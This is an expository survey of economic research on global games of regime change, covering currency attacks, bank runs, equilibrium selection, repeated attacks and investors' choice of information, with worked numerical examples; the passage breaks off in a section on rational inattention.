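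The reply works if each change selects one of the equilibria of the original game. But in the games that Weinstein and Yildiz study, a change can select any rationalizable outcome, including some that are not equilibria. Angeletos and Pavan's argument relies on speculators correctly understanding what an intervention means, which rationalizability alone doesn't guarantee. If Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem extended to Angeletos and Pavan's game, some of the selected outcomes might violate the predictions. So the reply shows that the predictions hold whichever equilibrium is played, but not that they survive every small error about beliefs.

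### Estimating a model with several equilibria

For empirical work, Angeletos and Pavan point to methods that economists developed for studying firms' decisions to enter a market. If a route can support one airline but not two, there are two equilibria, each with a different airline flying the route, and the theory doesn't determine which one occurs. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete. He showed that with two players it can still identify the parameters of interest, without the simplifying assumptions that economists had used to avoid multiple equilibria.

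With more players, the data may only narrow the parameters to a set. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, use the fact that any rule for choosing among equilibria must assign each one a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that, for some parameter values, entry by the first airline alone is the only equilibrium on 20 percent of routes and one of several on another 15 percent. The share of routes that this airline serves alone must then be between 20 and 35 percent. If the observed share is outside this range, those parameter values are wrong. The identified set contains all the parameter values that pass this check for every outcome.

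Ciliberto and Tamer applied the method to 2,742 American airline markets without assuming the same selection rule in each. Earlier studies had usually restricted how firms could differ, so that all equilibria had the same number of entrants. Without that restriction, they found that large airlines affected rivals' profits differently from low-cost ones, and that an airline's effect grew with its presence at the airports.

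The policy game would provide similar checks. Suppose some regimes with θ between 0.7 and 0.8 fell. This cannot happen in any equilibrium with r_min = 0.4, where the threshold is at most 0.6, so if the rest of the example is right, attacking must have cost less than 0.3. Interventions would provide more information, since a policy maker intervenes only if her θ lies between θ*_s and θ**_s. Collapses at θ below 0.6 are less informative about r_min, but if they became more frequent as θ rose, either the model would be wrong or F would differ between strong and weak regimes.

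This would be harder to apply than in the airline study. The observer has to measure θ, at least after the event, and a measurement error could make a regime appear to fall at a strength where the model rules out collapse. A collapse caused by an outside shock would have the same effect. When speculators are well informed, interventions are so rare that a sample may contain hardly any.

The observer may also be unsure what the players knew. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) addresses this with Bayes stable equilibrium, which covers all the rational-expectations outcomes that could arise if players had more information than the observer assumes. The observer therefore doesn't have to check every possible information structure. Angeletos and Pavan's observer is less uncertain, because she knows how the players get their information, though not which equilibrium they follow.

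### Extending the method to prices and learning

Angeletos and Pavan's elimination argument is specific to signalling by a policy maker. They propose looking for similar arguments where information comes from market prices or from learning over time. *Robust predictions in dynamic policy games* (Passadore and Xandri, 2024) comes closest to such an argument for prices. It studies a government that borrows abroad and can default, in a model where many bond prices are possible in equilibrium. Its predictions rely on what the government has already done.

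In their simplest example, a government can default and receive a certain payoff u, or repay and then play a coordination game with investors. That game has a good equilibrium worth u_h to the government and a bad one worth u_l, with u between the two. If the government repays, it must expect at least u on average, so the probability of the bad equilibrium is at most

(u_h − u)/(u_h − u_l)

Suppose a government gets 1 if it repays and the good equilibrium follows, 0 if it repays and the bad one follows, and 0.4 if it defaults. An observer who sees it repay can conclude that the chance of the bad equilibrium is at most 60 percent, because at any higher chance the government would have defaulted. In the full model, the same reasoning gives bounds on the average and variance of bond prices and on the probability of a debt crisis. A crisis is less likely after a government has repaid a large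 debt in hard times, because it wouldn't have repaid unless it expected good prices.

These predictions about prices hold in every equilibrium, but players in the model have no private information about payoffs, so prices don't combine private signals as they do in Angeletos and Werning's market. A corresponding result for that market might resemble their example with σ_x = 0.5, where only prices in a middle range are consistent with more than one regime threshold. An observer who saw any other price would know the threshold without knowing which equilibrium is played. But a prediction for every equilibrium would have to cover more than the linear prices and cutoff strategies they considered, and nobody seems to have published such an argument.

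On learning over time, Angeletos and Pavan mention a 2010 paper by Chassang in which players repeatedly decide whether to leave a joint venture. The game has several equilibria even with private noise, but global-games methods still rule out many outcomes. The multiplicity comes from the repetition, not from anything the players learn from a policy maker or a price.

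## A regime that is attacked more than once

Speculators who fail to break a currency peg can try again a month later, and by then everyone knows that the peg held. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) studies how this knowledge affects later attacks. In the model, players repeat the regime-change game for as long as the status quo stands, with θ fixed throughout. In each period, every player gets a new private signal of θ and decides whether to attack, with the same payoffs as before. Players know only their own signals and that the regime has survived, not how many others attacked. No player is large enough to influence later periods, so each does what is best in the current one.

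A player can combine all the signals received so far into one estimate of θ, whose noise σ shrinks over time. Angeletos and colleagues consider equilibria in which players attack when this estimate is low enough.

### What survival reveals

The first period is the basic game, so the regime falls if θ is below some threshold. If the regime survives to the second period, everyone knows that θ is above that threshold.

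Let b be the highest value that everyone knows θ to exceed, and suppose players expect a new attack to bring down regimes up to some t above b. As in the basic game, the cutoff estimate is then x* = t + σΦ⁻¹(t). With a flat prior, a player at this cutoff who ignored the regime's survival would put probability Φ((x* − t)/σ), which equals t, on θ being above t, and probability Φ((x* − b)/σ) on θ being above b. Given that θ is above b, the chance that the regime survives the new attack is the first probability divided by the second. The player is indifferent if this chance is 1 − c:

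t / Φ((t − b)/σ + Φ⁻¹(t)) = 1 − c

Without a lower bound, the denominator is 1 and the equation gives the static threshold, t = 1 − c. With a lower bound, the denominator is below 1, so t must be smaller than 1 − c. But under a flat prior, the first attack brings down every regime below 1 − c, which makes b equal to 1 − c from then on. A second attack is therefore impossible, however precise the players' later signals become, because t would have to be both above and below 1 − c.

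A lower bound below 1 − c, such as one a regulator might announce, can allow an attack. Let c = 0.4 and b = 0.3. The left-hand side of the equation is 1 at t = b, falls as t rises, and then returns to 1 at t = 1. If σ is above about 0.21, the left-hand side stays above 0.6 and nobody attacks. If σ is 0.1, it equals 0.6 at two points, t = 0.36 and t just under 0.60, and each gives an equilibrium with an attack. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, since no player acting alone can bring down a regime above 0.3.

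### How further attacks become possible

After a failed first attack, b can be below 1 − c only if the players started with some common information about θ. Suppose their prior is normal with mean z and standard deviation σ_z. This is equivalent to a flat prior plus the public signal z of the first section. A player at the cutoff now has an estimate m, the average of x* and z weighted by their precisions. With h for the square root of the combined precision, 1/σ² + 1/σ_z², the condition for a further attack becomes

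Φ(h(m − t)) / Φ(h(m − b)) = 1 − c

In this example, c = 0.4, z = 1.5 and σ_z = 1, and every player receives one signal with noise 1 in each period. The players initially think the regime is probably strong, so few attack, and the first attack brings down only regimes with strength below about 0.16. The table gives the possible thresholds of a second attack if nobody has attacked since the first period. The last column shows the lowest cost of attacking that would rule out the attack in that period.

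| Period | Noise in players' estimates | Possible thresholds of a second attack | Cost that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 0.71 to 0.25 | none | – |
| 17 | 0.24 | 0.38 or 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.29 or 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.21 or 0.56 | 0.59 |

In this example, new signals help attackers in two ways. They make the regime's survival less informative, because a player with a precise estimate well above 0.16 learns almost nothing from hearing that θ is above 0.16. They also reduce the weight players put on the prior, which favoured the regime.

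If the prior is pessimistic about the regime, discounting it discourages attacks instead. The first attack is then large and brings down every regime up to 1 − c or beyond. Later attacks can never reach as high as they would in a one-period game with the same signals, because survival is always good news about θ. For c up to one half, Angeletos and colleagues find that a single value of the prior mean separates the two cases:

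z̃ = 1 − c + (σ_z²/σ₁)(√(1 + σ₁²/σ_z²) − 1) Φ⁻¹(1 − c)

where σ₁ is the noise in the first period. In the example z̃ is about 0.70. If z is at or below this value, there is only one equilibrium, and nobody attacks after the first period. If z is above it, there are infinitely many, and some of them contain any number of attacks one cares to name.

For c above one half, there are three cutoffs. With c = 0.6 and the same noise, they are about 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. Below 0.25, only the first attack takes place. Between 0.25 and 0.30, there may be a few more equilibria, but attacks stop for good after some date. Above 0.30, there are infinitely many equilibria, which differ at least in the date of the second attack. Above 0.40, there can again be any number of attacks.

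### Quiet phases and dangerous ones

Each of these periods would have a single equilibrium if players could attack only then, because private signals are precise enough relative to the prior. With repeated chances to attack, the regime's survival removes the lower dominance region, so iterated deletion of dominated strategies can no longer start from below. Once everyone knows that θ is above 0.16, no signal is low enough to make a player attack if no one else does. Staying out is then always an equilibrium, and when signals are precise enough, an equilibrium with an attack also exists.

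Everyone sees that the regime has survived, and players learn more from its survival the more aggressively they attacked. After an aggressive attack fails, they need much better signals before they can attack again. For example, if the second attack comes in period 17 with a threshold of 0.43 and fails, a third is impossible until about period 170. With a threshold of 0.38, a third is impossible until about period 93. The regime therefore passes through quiet phases, in which nobody can profitably attack, and dangerous ones, in which an attack may come at any time or not at all, even though θ never changes.

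A central bank could prolong a quiet phase by making attacks more expensive. The table shows that this gets harder as speculators learn, and Angeletos and colleagues suggest that some defences may only postpone a crisis. They also point out that the defence itself may convey information, as in their signalling game.

An observer who knows θ can still predict the fate of some regimes. In the example, regimes with θ below 0.16 fall at once, and those with θ above 0.6 survive in every equilibrium of the kind considered. Speculators may attack these strong regimes repeatedly, and θ doesn't determine when or how many times. A regime with θ between 0.16 and 0.6 falls in some equilibria and survives in others, so the observer can't predict its fate. Under common knowledge of θ, that would be true of every regime with θ between 0 and 1.

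### When survival is weaker evidence

The example requires θ to stay the same for a long time, which is a strong assumption about a central bank's reserves or a government's popularity. If the strength of the regime also depends on random shocks that everyone observes, the analysis barely changes, except that a bad enough shock makes an attack inevitable. Shocks that nobody observes matter more, because a weak regime may then have survived by luck. Players with very low signals may therefore attack in any period, and the lower dominance region returns.

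Angeletos and colleagues prove that if such shocks are small enough, essentially every equilibrium of the original game has a close counterpart. But if the shocks stay a fixed size while private signals in the second period become ever more precise, that period again has a single outcome. Better private information can therefore first create several equilibria and then remove them. Several equilibria persist only while players learn something substantial from the regime's survival that they can't learn from their own signals.

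If players also see a new public signal in each period, the game has several equilibria whatever the prior mean, because sufficiently bad news always makes an attack possible and not attacking remains an equilibrium after the first period.

Failed attacks can also encourage new ones. In the *Supplement to “Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change”* (2007), players get noisy signals of the size of the last attack, which indirectly inform them about θ. A public report that the attack was large may offset the evidence of strength from the regime's survival, and a second attack can follow immediately.

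### Partners who can leave and investors who can wait

In these games, the past matters only through the information it reveals. *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) studies joint ventures in which several equilibria survive private noise because the partners' expectations about the future also matter.

In a simple example, two partners each earn about 1 in every period in which both stay, and a payoff one period later counts for 0.7 as much. A partner who leaves gets nothing, and one who stays while the other leaves loses L. The return usually varies only slightly, but in rare periods it is so good or so bad that the choice is obvious. Each partner sees the return with some error. When that error is small, the partners take the risk-dominant action in each period, so they stay if the value they expect from staying together exceeds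 L. That value is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, if they expect the venture to last, and 1 if they expect it to end next period.

When the loss L is between 1 and 3.3, both expectations are self-fulfilling. The partners stay when L is below 1 and leave when it is above 3.3. Under common knowledge, by contrast, staying and leaving would both be equilibria for any positive L. The size of this loss determines which outcomes are possible even though, with precise signals, hardly anyone is left alone.

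Players may also act only once but choose when. In Dasgupta (2007), *Coordination and delay in global games*, they can commit irreversibly at the start, or wait for accurate private information and accept a lower payoff. As noise vanishes, coordination fails less often than when everyone must move simultaneously, as long as acting early yields a higher payoff than acting late. A cautious player can wait instead of giving up the project. Larson (2016), in *Strategic Delay in Global Games*, similarly finds that when the loss from delay is small enough, efficient investment happens whenever it is "worth waiting for", even where the static game would select the safe action.

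Lower delay costs don't always improve coordination, though. *Coordination, learning, and delay* finds that players coordinate most efficiently when waiting has an intermediate cost. *The effect of options on coordination* finds that having longer to wait for others to act helps players reach the good equilibrium, but being able to put off one's own effort harms coordination. Very patient players may end up with almost nothing from a project with enormous returns.

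### How fast players learn

*Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) studies attacks that take effect with a lag, for example because each one drains reserves that the central bank will need in the next period. The paper uses the opposite sign for θ, but this report keeps the convention that a high θ means a strong regime. Attacking in period n pays Aₙ₋₁ − θ, where Aₙ₋₁ is the size of the previous attack, and staying out pays 0. The regime never falls outright, so players learn only from private signals, not from its survival. Since players respond to past play, each initial attack A₀ leads to a single path, and the main question is whether A₀ still matters in the long run.

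Players attack if their estimate of θ is below a cutoff mₙ, which starts at A₀ and then follows

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ − √(σₙ₋₁² + σₙ²) Φ⁻¹(mₙ)

where σₙ is the noise in their estimates in period n. The cutoff always moves towards 1/2, the risk-dominant threshold, but its steps shrink with the noise. If players learn slowly, the steps add up to enough to reach 1/2 from any starting point. If they learn fast, the cutoff stops short. Koh and colleagues show that the dividing line is precision that grows with the square of time.

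If players receive one equally precise signal per period, the precision of their information grows only in proportion to time, and the effect of the initial attack eventually disappears. If they instead meet in random pairs and share everything they know, precision doubles every period. Starting from A₀ = 0.8 and noise of 0.1, the cutoff then settles at about 0.61. Everyone ends up attacking a regime of strength 0.6, which they would not attack if they learned more slowly.

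When signals are precise but learning is slow, nearly everyone may take the same action for a long time and then switch almost at once. In Angeletos and colleagues' model, a sudden attack during a dangerous phase reflects a change in what players expect of one another. Here such an attack occurs on the only possible path, so a sudden attack alone isn't enough evidence that the players have moved to a different equilibrium.

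## Investors who pay for more precise signals

In the repeated games, players become better informed by waiting. Investors also pay for information, by hiring analysts or buying data. *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change* (Szkup and Trevino, 2015) adds this choice to the regime-change game. Before acting, each player chooses the precision of a private signal and pays more for a more precise one. The signal's error is normally distributed, although players who could design their own signals would usually want a different kind of signal.

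In their example, foreign investors decide whether to enter an emerging economy, where a reform succeeds only if enough of them invest. Investing corresponds to attacking, and a successful attack is good for everyone. A high θ makes success easier in their paper, so their θ is written as 1 − θ here.

Players share a prior that θ is normal with mean z and standard deviation σ_z. This prior works like the public signal in the first section. Each player then chooses the noise σ_x in their private signal. As before, θ* is the regime threshold and x* is the cutoff signal.

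### What a more precise signal is worth

Players can make two kinds of error. They may attack a status quo that survives, which costs them c, or stay out when it falls, which costs them the gain of 1 − c that they could have had. Before paying for the signal, a player's expected payoff is what a perfectly informed player would get, minus the expected cost of the two errors:

B = (1 − c) Pr(falls) − c Pr(attack, survives) − (1 − c) Pr(stay out, falls)

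A more precise signal also leads the player to adjust the cutoff x*. But x* was already the best cutoff, so a small adjustment makes no difference to the payoff. What remains is that the signal matches θ more closely. With τ = 1/σ_x² and τ_z = 1/σ_z² for the two precisions, Szkup and Trevino's formula for the value of a little more precision is

dB/dτ = p(x*, θ*) / (2τ(τ + τ_z))

where p(x*, θ*) is the joint probability density of a signal exactly at the cutoff and a θ exactly at the threshold. Extra precision therefore pays off in near misses, when the regime is close to falling and the player is close to changing their mind.

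When c = 0.5, z = 0.5 and σ_z = 1, the cutoff and the threshold are both 0.5 at every level of noise.

| Private noise σ_x | Chance of attacking and failing | Chance of missing a success | Expected payoff before the signal's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.176 |
| 0.25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.211 |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.234 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.250 |

If the prior mean is 2.5 instead, and the other players' noise is 0.5, the status quo falls less than 1 percent of the time, so a player who always stays out is almost never wrong. Even perfect information is worth only about 0.004.

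Szkup and Trevino find that better public information does not always lead investors to buy less private information when the outcome is in doubt. In the example with z = 0.5 and σ_x = 0.5, doubling the precision of the prior raises the value of extra private precision by about 18 percent. A more precise prior centred on the threshold makes it more likely that θ is close to the threshold, where errors are most common. If the prior mean is far from the threshold, a more precise prior makes errors rarer and private information less valuable.

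### Why everyone buys the same amount

No single player can move the threshold θ*, so all players take it as given. They also have the same prior and face the same prices, so they all solve the same problem. If that problem has only one solution, they all choose it, and no player is better informed than another in equilibrium.

To ensure a single solution, Szkup and Trevino have to assume that the cost of precision rises at an increasing rate and that every player starts with a free signal that is already fairly precise. Without the free signal, the value of extra precision could rise at first, as Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out, so buying a little might be worse than buying either nothing or a lot.

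The free signal also helps to make the equilibrium unique. It has to be precise enough, relative to the prior, for the attack to have a single equilibrium whatever precision players choose. Even then, there could be one equilibrium in which everyone buys a lot of precision because the others do, and another in which everyone buys little. Szkup and Trevino rule this out by making the free signal even more precise. Further purchases then hardly move θ*, so how much precision a player wants to buy depends little on how much others buy.

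### Acting alike without being equally informed

Players in this game want to attack when the others do and, as one might expect, they usually also want precise signals when the others have them. Suppose the players' prior is that the status quo is strong, so they rarely attack. If the others get better signals, they give less weight to the prior and attack more often, which raises θ*. An attack is then less likely to fail, so knowing θ becomes more useful.

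Szkup and Trevino show that this need not hold when c differs from one half. Their formulas imply that if a player expects to attack more than half the time and the others expect to attack less than half the time, or the reverse, extra precision becomes less valuable to that player as the others become better informed.

For example, let c = 0.4, z = 0.65 and σ_z = 1. A player with noise of 1 attacks 57 percent of the time, because at this cost an attack is worthwhile at slightly worse than even odds. The others, whose noise is only 0.1, attack 49 percent of the time. If the others' signals improve further, θ* rises slightly towards 0.6. The poorly informed player then attacks even more often and benefits less from information. In this example, the effect is less than a tenth of a percent of the value of extra precision. The failure also cannot occur when everyone has bought the same precision.

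### Signals that other players also see

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2009), in *Knowing What Others Know*, reach a more general conclusion for a different class of games. Each player chooses a number and loses more the further it is from θ and from the average of the others' numbers. If players want to do what others do, they also want to know what others know, and this can create several equilibria.

Suppose, for example, that a player who picks the number a loses ½(a − θ)² + ½(a − ā)², where ā is the average choice. The prior for θ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Players can buy a signal of θ whose error has standard deviation 0.5 and is the same for every buyer. If nobody else buys it, the average stays at 0, so the signal only helps a player get closer to θ and is worth 0.2. If everybody else buys it, the average moves with the signal, including its error, so the signal helps a player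 get closer to both θ and the average and is worth 0.8. At any price between 0.2 and 0.8, there is one equilibrium in which everybody buys the signal and another in which nobody does.

If each buyer's signal instead has its own independent error, it is worth only 0.56 when everybody buys, because a player can no longer learn from it which mistake the others are making. Two equilibria still exist, but over a smaller range of prices, because players must still choose between one fixed signal and none. *Information Choice Technologies* (2012) compares ways of modelling the purchase of information and identifies the choice of how much public information to observe as a source of multiple equilibria.

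Szkup and Trevino's players choose precision on a continuous scale and can't buy a signal that others also see. The effect of the others' information also depends on the payoffs. When players choose numbers, any improvement in the others' information makes the average choice follow θ more closely, which makes knowing θ more valuable. In the regime-change game, such an improvement matters to a player only if it moves θ*, which it may do in either direction.

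### Buying too much or too little

Because players take θ* as given, they ignore how their combined purchases change it. If more precision for everyone raises θ*, attacks succeed at some values of θ where they used to fail, and each attacker gains 1 at those values. Players don't count this benefit when deciding how much precision to buy, so they buy too little. If more precision for everyone lowers θ*, they buy too much.

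Which case applies depends mainly on the prior. With c = 0.5, σ_z = 1 and z = 1.5, the status quo looks strong, and reducing everyone's noise from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.08 to 0.27. With z = −0.5, the status quo looks weak, and the same reduction in noise lowers the threshold from 0.92 to 0.73. In both cases, better-informed players rely less on the prior, and the threshold moves towards 0.5. Szkup and Trevino find that for each cost there is only one prior mean at which players may buy the right amount of precision.

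"Too little" here means that all players would gain if they all bought slightly more precision, though they might gain even more if they all bought none. *Information Structure and Comparative Statics in Simple Global Games* (Szkup, 2014) shows that the threshold can change direction as precision rises. For c = 0.4, z = 0.65 and σ_z = 1, it falls from 0.634 at a noise of 1 to about 0.598 at 0.2, then rises to 0.6. Players with very precise signals would then benefit from slightly more precision, but they would have had a higher threshold without paying for any if they had all kept the noisier signal.

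Szkup and Trevino's measure counts only the players' own payoffs. That is appropriate when the players are investors in a reform, but if they are attacking a currency, the central bank would judge their information differently.

### When precision makes a crisis more likely

In these examples, precision matters because it reduces the weight of the prior. *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games* (Iachan and Nenov, 2014) shows that precision matters even with a flat prior if payoffs depend on θ.

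They allow the gain from a successful attack to grow as θ falls, and the loss from a failed one to grow as θ rises. With noisier signals, a player at the cutoff considers extreme values of θ more likely. If the gain is more sensitive to θ than the loss is, this makes attacking more attractive and the threshold rises. If the loss is more sensitive, the threshold falls.

A successful currency attack earns more when the economy is weaker, because the devaluation is larger, while a failed attack costs only the transaction fee. In this case, more precise information makes a crisis less likely. In a standard model of a bank run, a depositor who withdraws from a bank that survives gives up a share of its later profits, which are larger if the bank is strong. If the bank fails, what depositors receive does not depend on θ. Here, more precise information makes a run more likely.

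The table gives the threshold for three sets of payoffs, all chosen so that the threshold is 0.60 when noise vanishes. With fixed payoffs, success brings a gain of 0.6 and failure brings a loss of 0.4. The currency column replaces the gain with 1.2 − θ, and the bank column replaces the loss with θ − 0.2.

| Noise | Fixed payoffs | Currency attack | Bank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
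| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

An informative prior also has the effect described above. Whether transparency prevents crises therefore depends on who bears which risk, so advice that suits currency markets may be wrong for banks.

### How information choice amplifies bad news

A credit rating downgrade can change both what investors believe and how much they want to know. In *Information Choice and Amplification of Financial Crises* (Ahnert and Kakhbod, 2017), investors first see a public signal of θ, such as a credit rating. Each then either pays for a private signal that reveals θ almost exactly or relies on a noisier free one. An attack here is a creditor's refusal to roll over a loan.

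The choice is all or nothing, as in the example with two equilibria above, but the cost of information varies across investors and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some investors would buy information even if nobody else did, and others would not buy it even if everybody else did. These groups act like the dominance regions of the basic game. With these groups and sufficiently precise free signals, the game has a single equilibrium.

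Suppose a good rating worsens but remains favourable. The outcome becomes less certain, so information becomes more valuable and more creditors buy it. Buyers put less weight on the favourable rating, so they are more willing to withdraw than creditors who rely on it. Their withdrawals raise the threshold more than the downgrade alone would.

If the rating was already bad, a downgrade removes most of the remaining doubt, so fewer creditors pay for information. Those who stop buying it rely on the bad rating and withdraw. The threshold again rises more than it would have if the share of buyers had stayed the same.

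To see the size of the effect, suppose a creditor gains 0.75 by withdrawing in time and loses 0.75 by withdrawing needlessly. The public signal has noise of 1, and the free private signal has noise of 0.5.

| Downgrade | Share who buy, before and after | Threshold before | Threshold after | Threshold after, if the share had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.5 to 1 | 5% → 9% | 0.283 | 0.391 | 0.385 |
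| From 0 to −0.5 | 9% → 5% | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.706 |

Letting investors choose their information increases the effect of the first downgrade by about 6 percent and that of the second by 11 percent. The increase would be larger if many investors had costs close to the level at which they would just be willing to buy the more precise signal, because a downgrade would then change more investors' decisions about whether to buy it.

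As evidence, Ahnert and Kakhbod show that Google searches for Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the Greek crisis rose after bad news and before each crisis peaked. This fits the model, but people search for whatever is in the news, and most of those searching were not creditors. The official inquiry into the American financial crisis provides more relevant evidence. The head of Bear Stearns's prime brokerage told the inquiry that hedge-fund clients asked about the bank's condition more often from early 2008, after its first quarterly loss and before the run in March.

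In this model, a government that wants to prevent a crisis should tax the purchase of information when public news is good but worsening, and subsidize it when public news is bad. This advice is hard to follow because the government has to know which case it is in, and the boundary between them depends on the creditors' payoffs and the precision of their free signals.

### Buying after a first look

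In all these models, players decide what information to buy before they have any private information. People more often form an impression first and then decide whether to investigate. In *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, Liao and Szkup (2026) study a game in which players have a flat prior, see one private signal for free, and can then pay for a second. Their θ has the opposite sign, so a high value means a weak regime, and they write γ for the cost called c here.

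Players with a very low first signal attack at once, and those with a very high one stay out. Only players in between, who are unsure, buy the second signal.

Liao and Szkup prove that when θ is at the regime threshold, the share of players who attack is 1 − c. The threshold in the basic regime-change game therefore stays at 1 − c, the same as when nobody can buy a signal. This holds for any price and any precision of either signal. It also holds if players can buy many signals one after another, choose among sources of different quality, or differ in their information costs and access to information. If they differ in c as well, the share is the average of 1 − c across players.

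Cheaper information still affects what happens away from the threshold. More players attack a regime that is going to fall, and fewer attack one that is going to survive. Players make better decisions individually, but this doesn't change which regimes fall.

### The flows that cancel

The result is surprising because the players who buy are not a random sample. If everybody got the second signal for free, this would be the basic game with more precise signals, so a share 1 − c would attack at the threshold. Charging for the second signal changes the actions of two groups, both of which now act on the first signal alone. Some players with high first signals stay out but would have attacked if they had seen the second, and some with low first signals attack but would have stayed out. When θ is at the threshold, the two groups are the same size.

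With payoffs of 1 − c and −c, each group's size equals the price of the signal. At a price of 0.01, each contains 1 percent of the players. The reason lies in when players start to buy. If a player's first signal is high enough, a second is worthless. As the first signal falls, the value of the second rises from zero until it reaches the price, and the player starts to buy.

With a flat prior, lowering the first signal slightly has the same effect as raising the regime threshold by the same amount. Raising the threshold changes a player's payoff only if θ is right at the threshold and the player attacks. The payoff then rises by 1, from a loss of c to a gain of 1 − c. The value of the second signal therefore rises at a rate equal to the probability density that θ is at the threshold and the second signal leads the player to attack. Adding up this density over all the players who don't buy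 gives both the size of the first group and the total rise in value, which is the price. The same reasoning, starting from very low first signals, gives the size of the second group.

A similar sum works when players can buy any number of signals. Under the best plan, a player's expected payoff after paying for signals is 0 if the first signal is very high and 1 − c if it is very low. As the first signal falls between these extremes, the payoff rises at a rate equal to the joint density of θ being at the threshold and the player attacking. Summing this rate over all first signals gives the share of players who attack at the threshold, which must equal the total rise of 1 − c. The argument requires only that players buy signals and act in their own best interest.

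An informative prior breaks the link between beliefs and numbers of players. If players' prior is that the regime is strong, their estimates of θ are high even when θ is at the threshold. More of them might then switch to attacking after a second signal, and fewer might switch to staying out, so cheaper information raises the threshold. With c = 0.5, z = 1.5, σ_z = 1 and noise of 1 in each signal, giving everyone a free second signal raises the threshold from 0.08 to 0.17. With a vague prior (σ_z = 5), the threshold rises only from 0.484 to 0.489.

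Liao and Szkup argue that the flat prior fairly describes the uncertainty before a crisis. That is plausible for a sudden panic, but less so for a bank with a published credit rating, for which Ahnert and Kakhbod's model seems more realistic.

### A planner who decides who learns more

Liao and Szkup then ask what a planner could achieve by choosing who gets a second signal, while leaving players free to decide how to act on it. The planner wants attacks to succeed as often as possible, so "attack" here means a socially desirable action, such as investing in a joint project. Coordination fails when too few people take part in a project that could have succeeded.

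The best rule is to offer the second signal only to players who would otherwise stay out. The signal may persuade them to attack, whereas its only possible effect on the decision of a player who already plans to attack is to deter them. Compared with this rule, too many players who already plan to attack buy the signal in equilibrium, and too few of those who would otherwise stay out do.

Let c = 0.5 and let the two signals be equally precise. Players then attack if their average signal is below the threshold. When θ is at the threshold, half of them see a low first signal and attack. The other half get a second signal, and for a quarter of these it is low enough to bring the average below the threshold. The share who attack is

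1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8

The attack therefore succeeds for every θ up to 0.625 instead of 0.5. The planner gains most at c = 0.5, where players are hardest to predict. At c = 0.1 or 0.9, the rule raises the threshold by only about 0.05.

With more signals available, the planner keeps sending them to each unwilling player until that player would attack.

| Largest number of signals per player | Attack succeeds up to θ = |
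|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.688 |
| 5 | 0.754 |
| 10 | 0.824 |
| 100 | 0.944 |

As the number grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, and coordination failure disappears. When θ is at the threshold, each signal is as likely to be too low as too high, so a player's average moves above and below the threshold. Eventually almost every player's average is below it, and the planner stops there. The players aren't fooled, because the signals they have seen by then do make attacking the better choice.

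The planner's calculation leaves out the cost of the signals, which would matter if convincing someone took a hundred of them. A planner could also use the same method in reverse, to protect a bank, by offering the second signal only to depositors about to withdraw. At c = 0.5, this would lower the threshold to 0.375.

### Why subsidies don't help

The planner has to know each player's first signal to follow the rule. A government normally sees only whether someone bought information and what they did afterwards. Liao and Szkup show that refunding some or all of the signal's price based on these actions never changes the threshold.

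A refund to every buyer is just a lower price, which has no effect on the threshold. A refund only to buyers who then attack also leaves the threshold unchanged, because two effects cancel exactly. The refund makes buyers more willing to attack, but it also attracts players who would otherwise have attacked at once, and some of them stay out after seeing the second signal. Even with a full refund, a player with a very high first signal still expects a payoff of 0 and one with a very low first signal still expects 1 − c, so the share attacking at the threshold remains 1 − c.

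In Ahnert and Kakhbod's model, taxes and subsidies do change the threshold, because investors share a public signal. Informed investors give that signal less weight, so a policy that changes how many investors are informed also changes how much the signal affects the outcome.

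## Investors who choose what their signals tell apart

In Szkup and Trevino's model, a player with a more precise signal learns more about every value of θ. An analyst can instead concentrate on one question, such as whether a bank has enough capital to survive the month, and ignore everything else about the bank. Yang's *Coordination with flexible information acquisition* (2015) lets players do this by choosing how their signal depends on θ, so they decide which values to tell apart and how reliably.

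A player who can only attack or stay out needs just two signals, one for each action. Finer signals would cost more without changing what the player does. Choosing a signal therefore amounts to choosing a rule s(θ), the probability of attacking at each θ.

### Paying for a fall in uncertainty

Yang calculates the cost of a signal by a method that Christopher Sims introduced to economics as rational inattention. The method measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible state and the sum runs over all the states. The cost of a signal is a unit cost μ times the expected reduction in entropy from the signal, which is called mutual information.

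Suppose a regime is equally likely to be weak or strong. Entropy is then ln 2, or about 0.69. After a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and entropy falls to 0.50. The signal therefore costs 0.19μ, while one that is always right costs 0.69μ.

The calculation uses only the probabilities of the two states, so the signal costs 0.19μ whether θ is 0.1 in one state and 0.9 in the other, or 0.499 and 0.501. Learning θ precisely costs more. If the prior is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a signal with normal noise of standard deviation 0.01 costs about 4.6μ. A signal that answers a single yes-or-no question costs at most 0.69μ, even if it separates 0.499 from 0.501 without error.

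### Coordinating on a cut-off

Yang's players decide whether to invest in a project that pays θ − 1 + m when a share m of them invest. We replace θ with 1 − θ, so that a high θ still means a strong regime, and write A for m. Attacking then pays A − θ and staying out pays 0, as in Koh and colleagues' game but without the lag.

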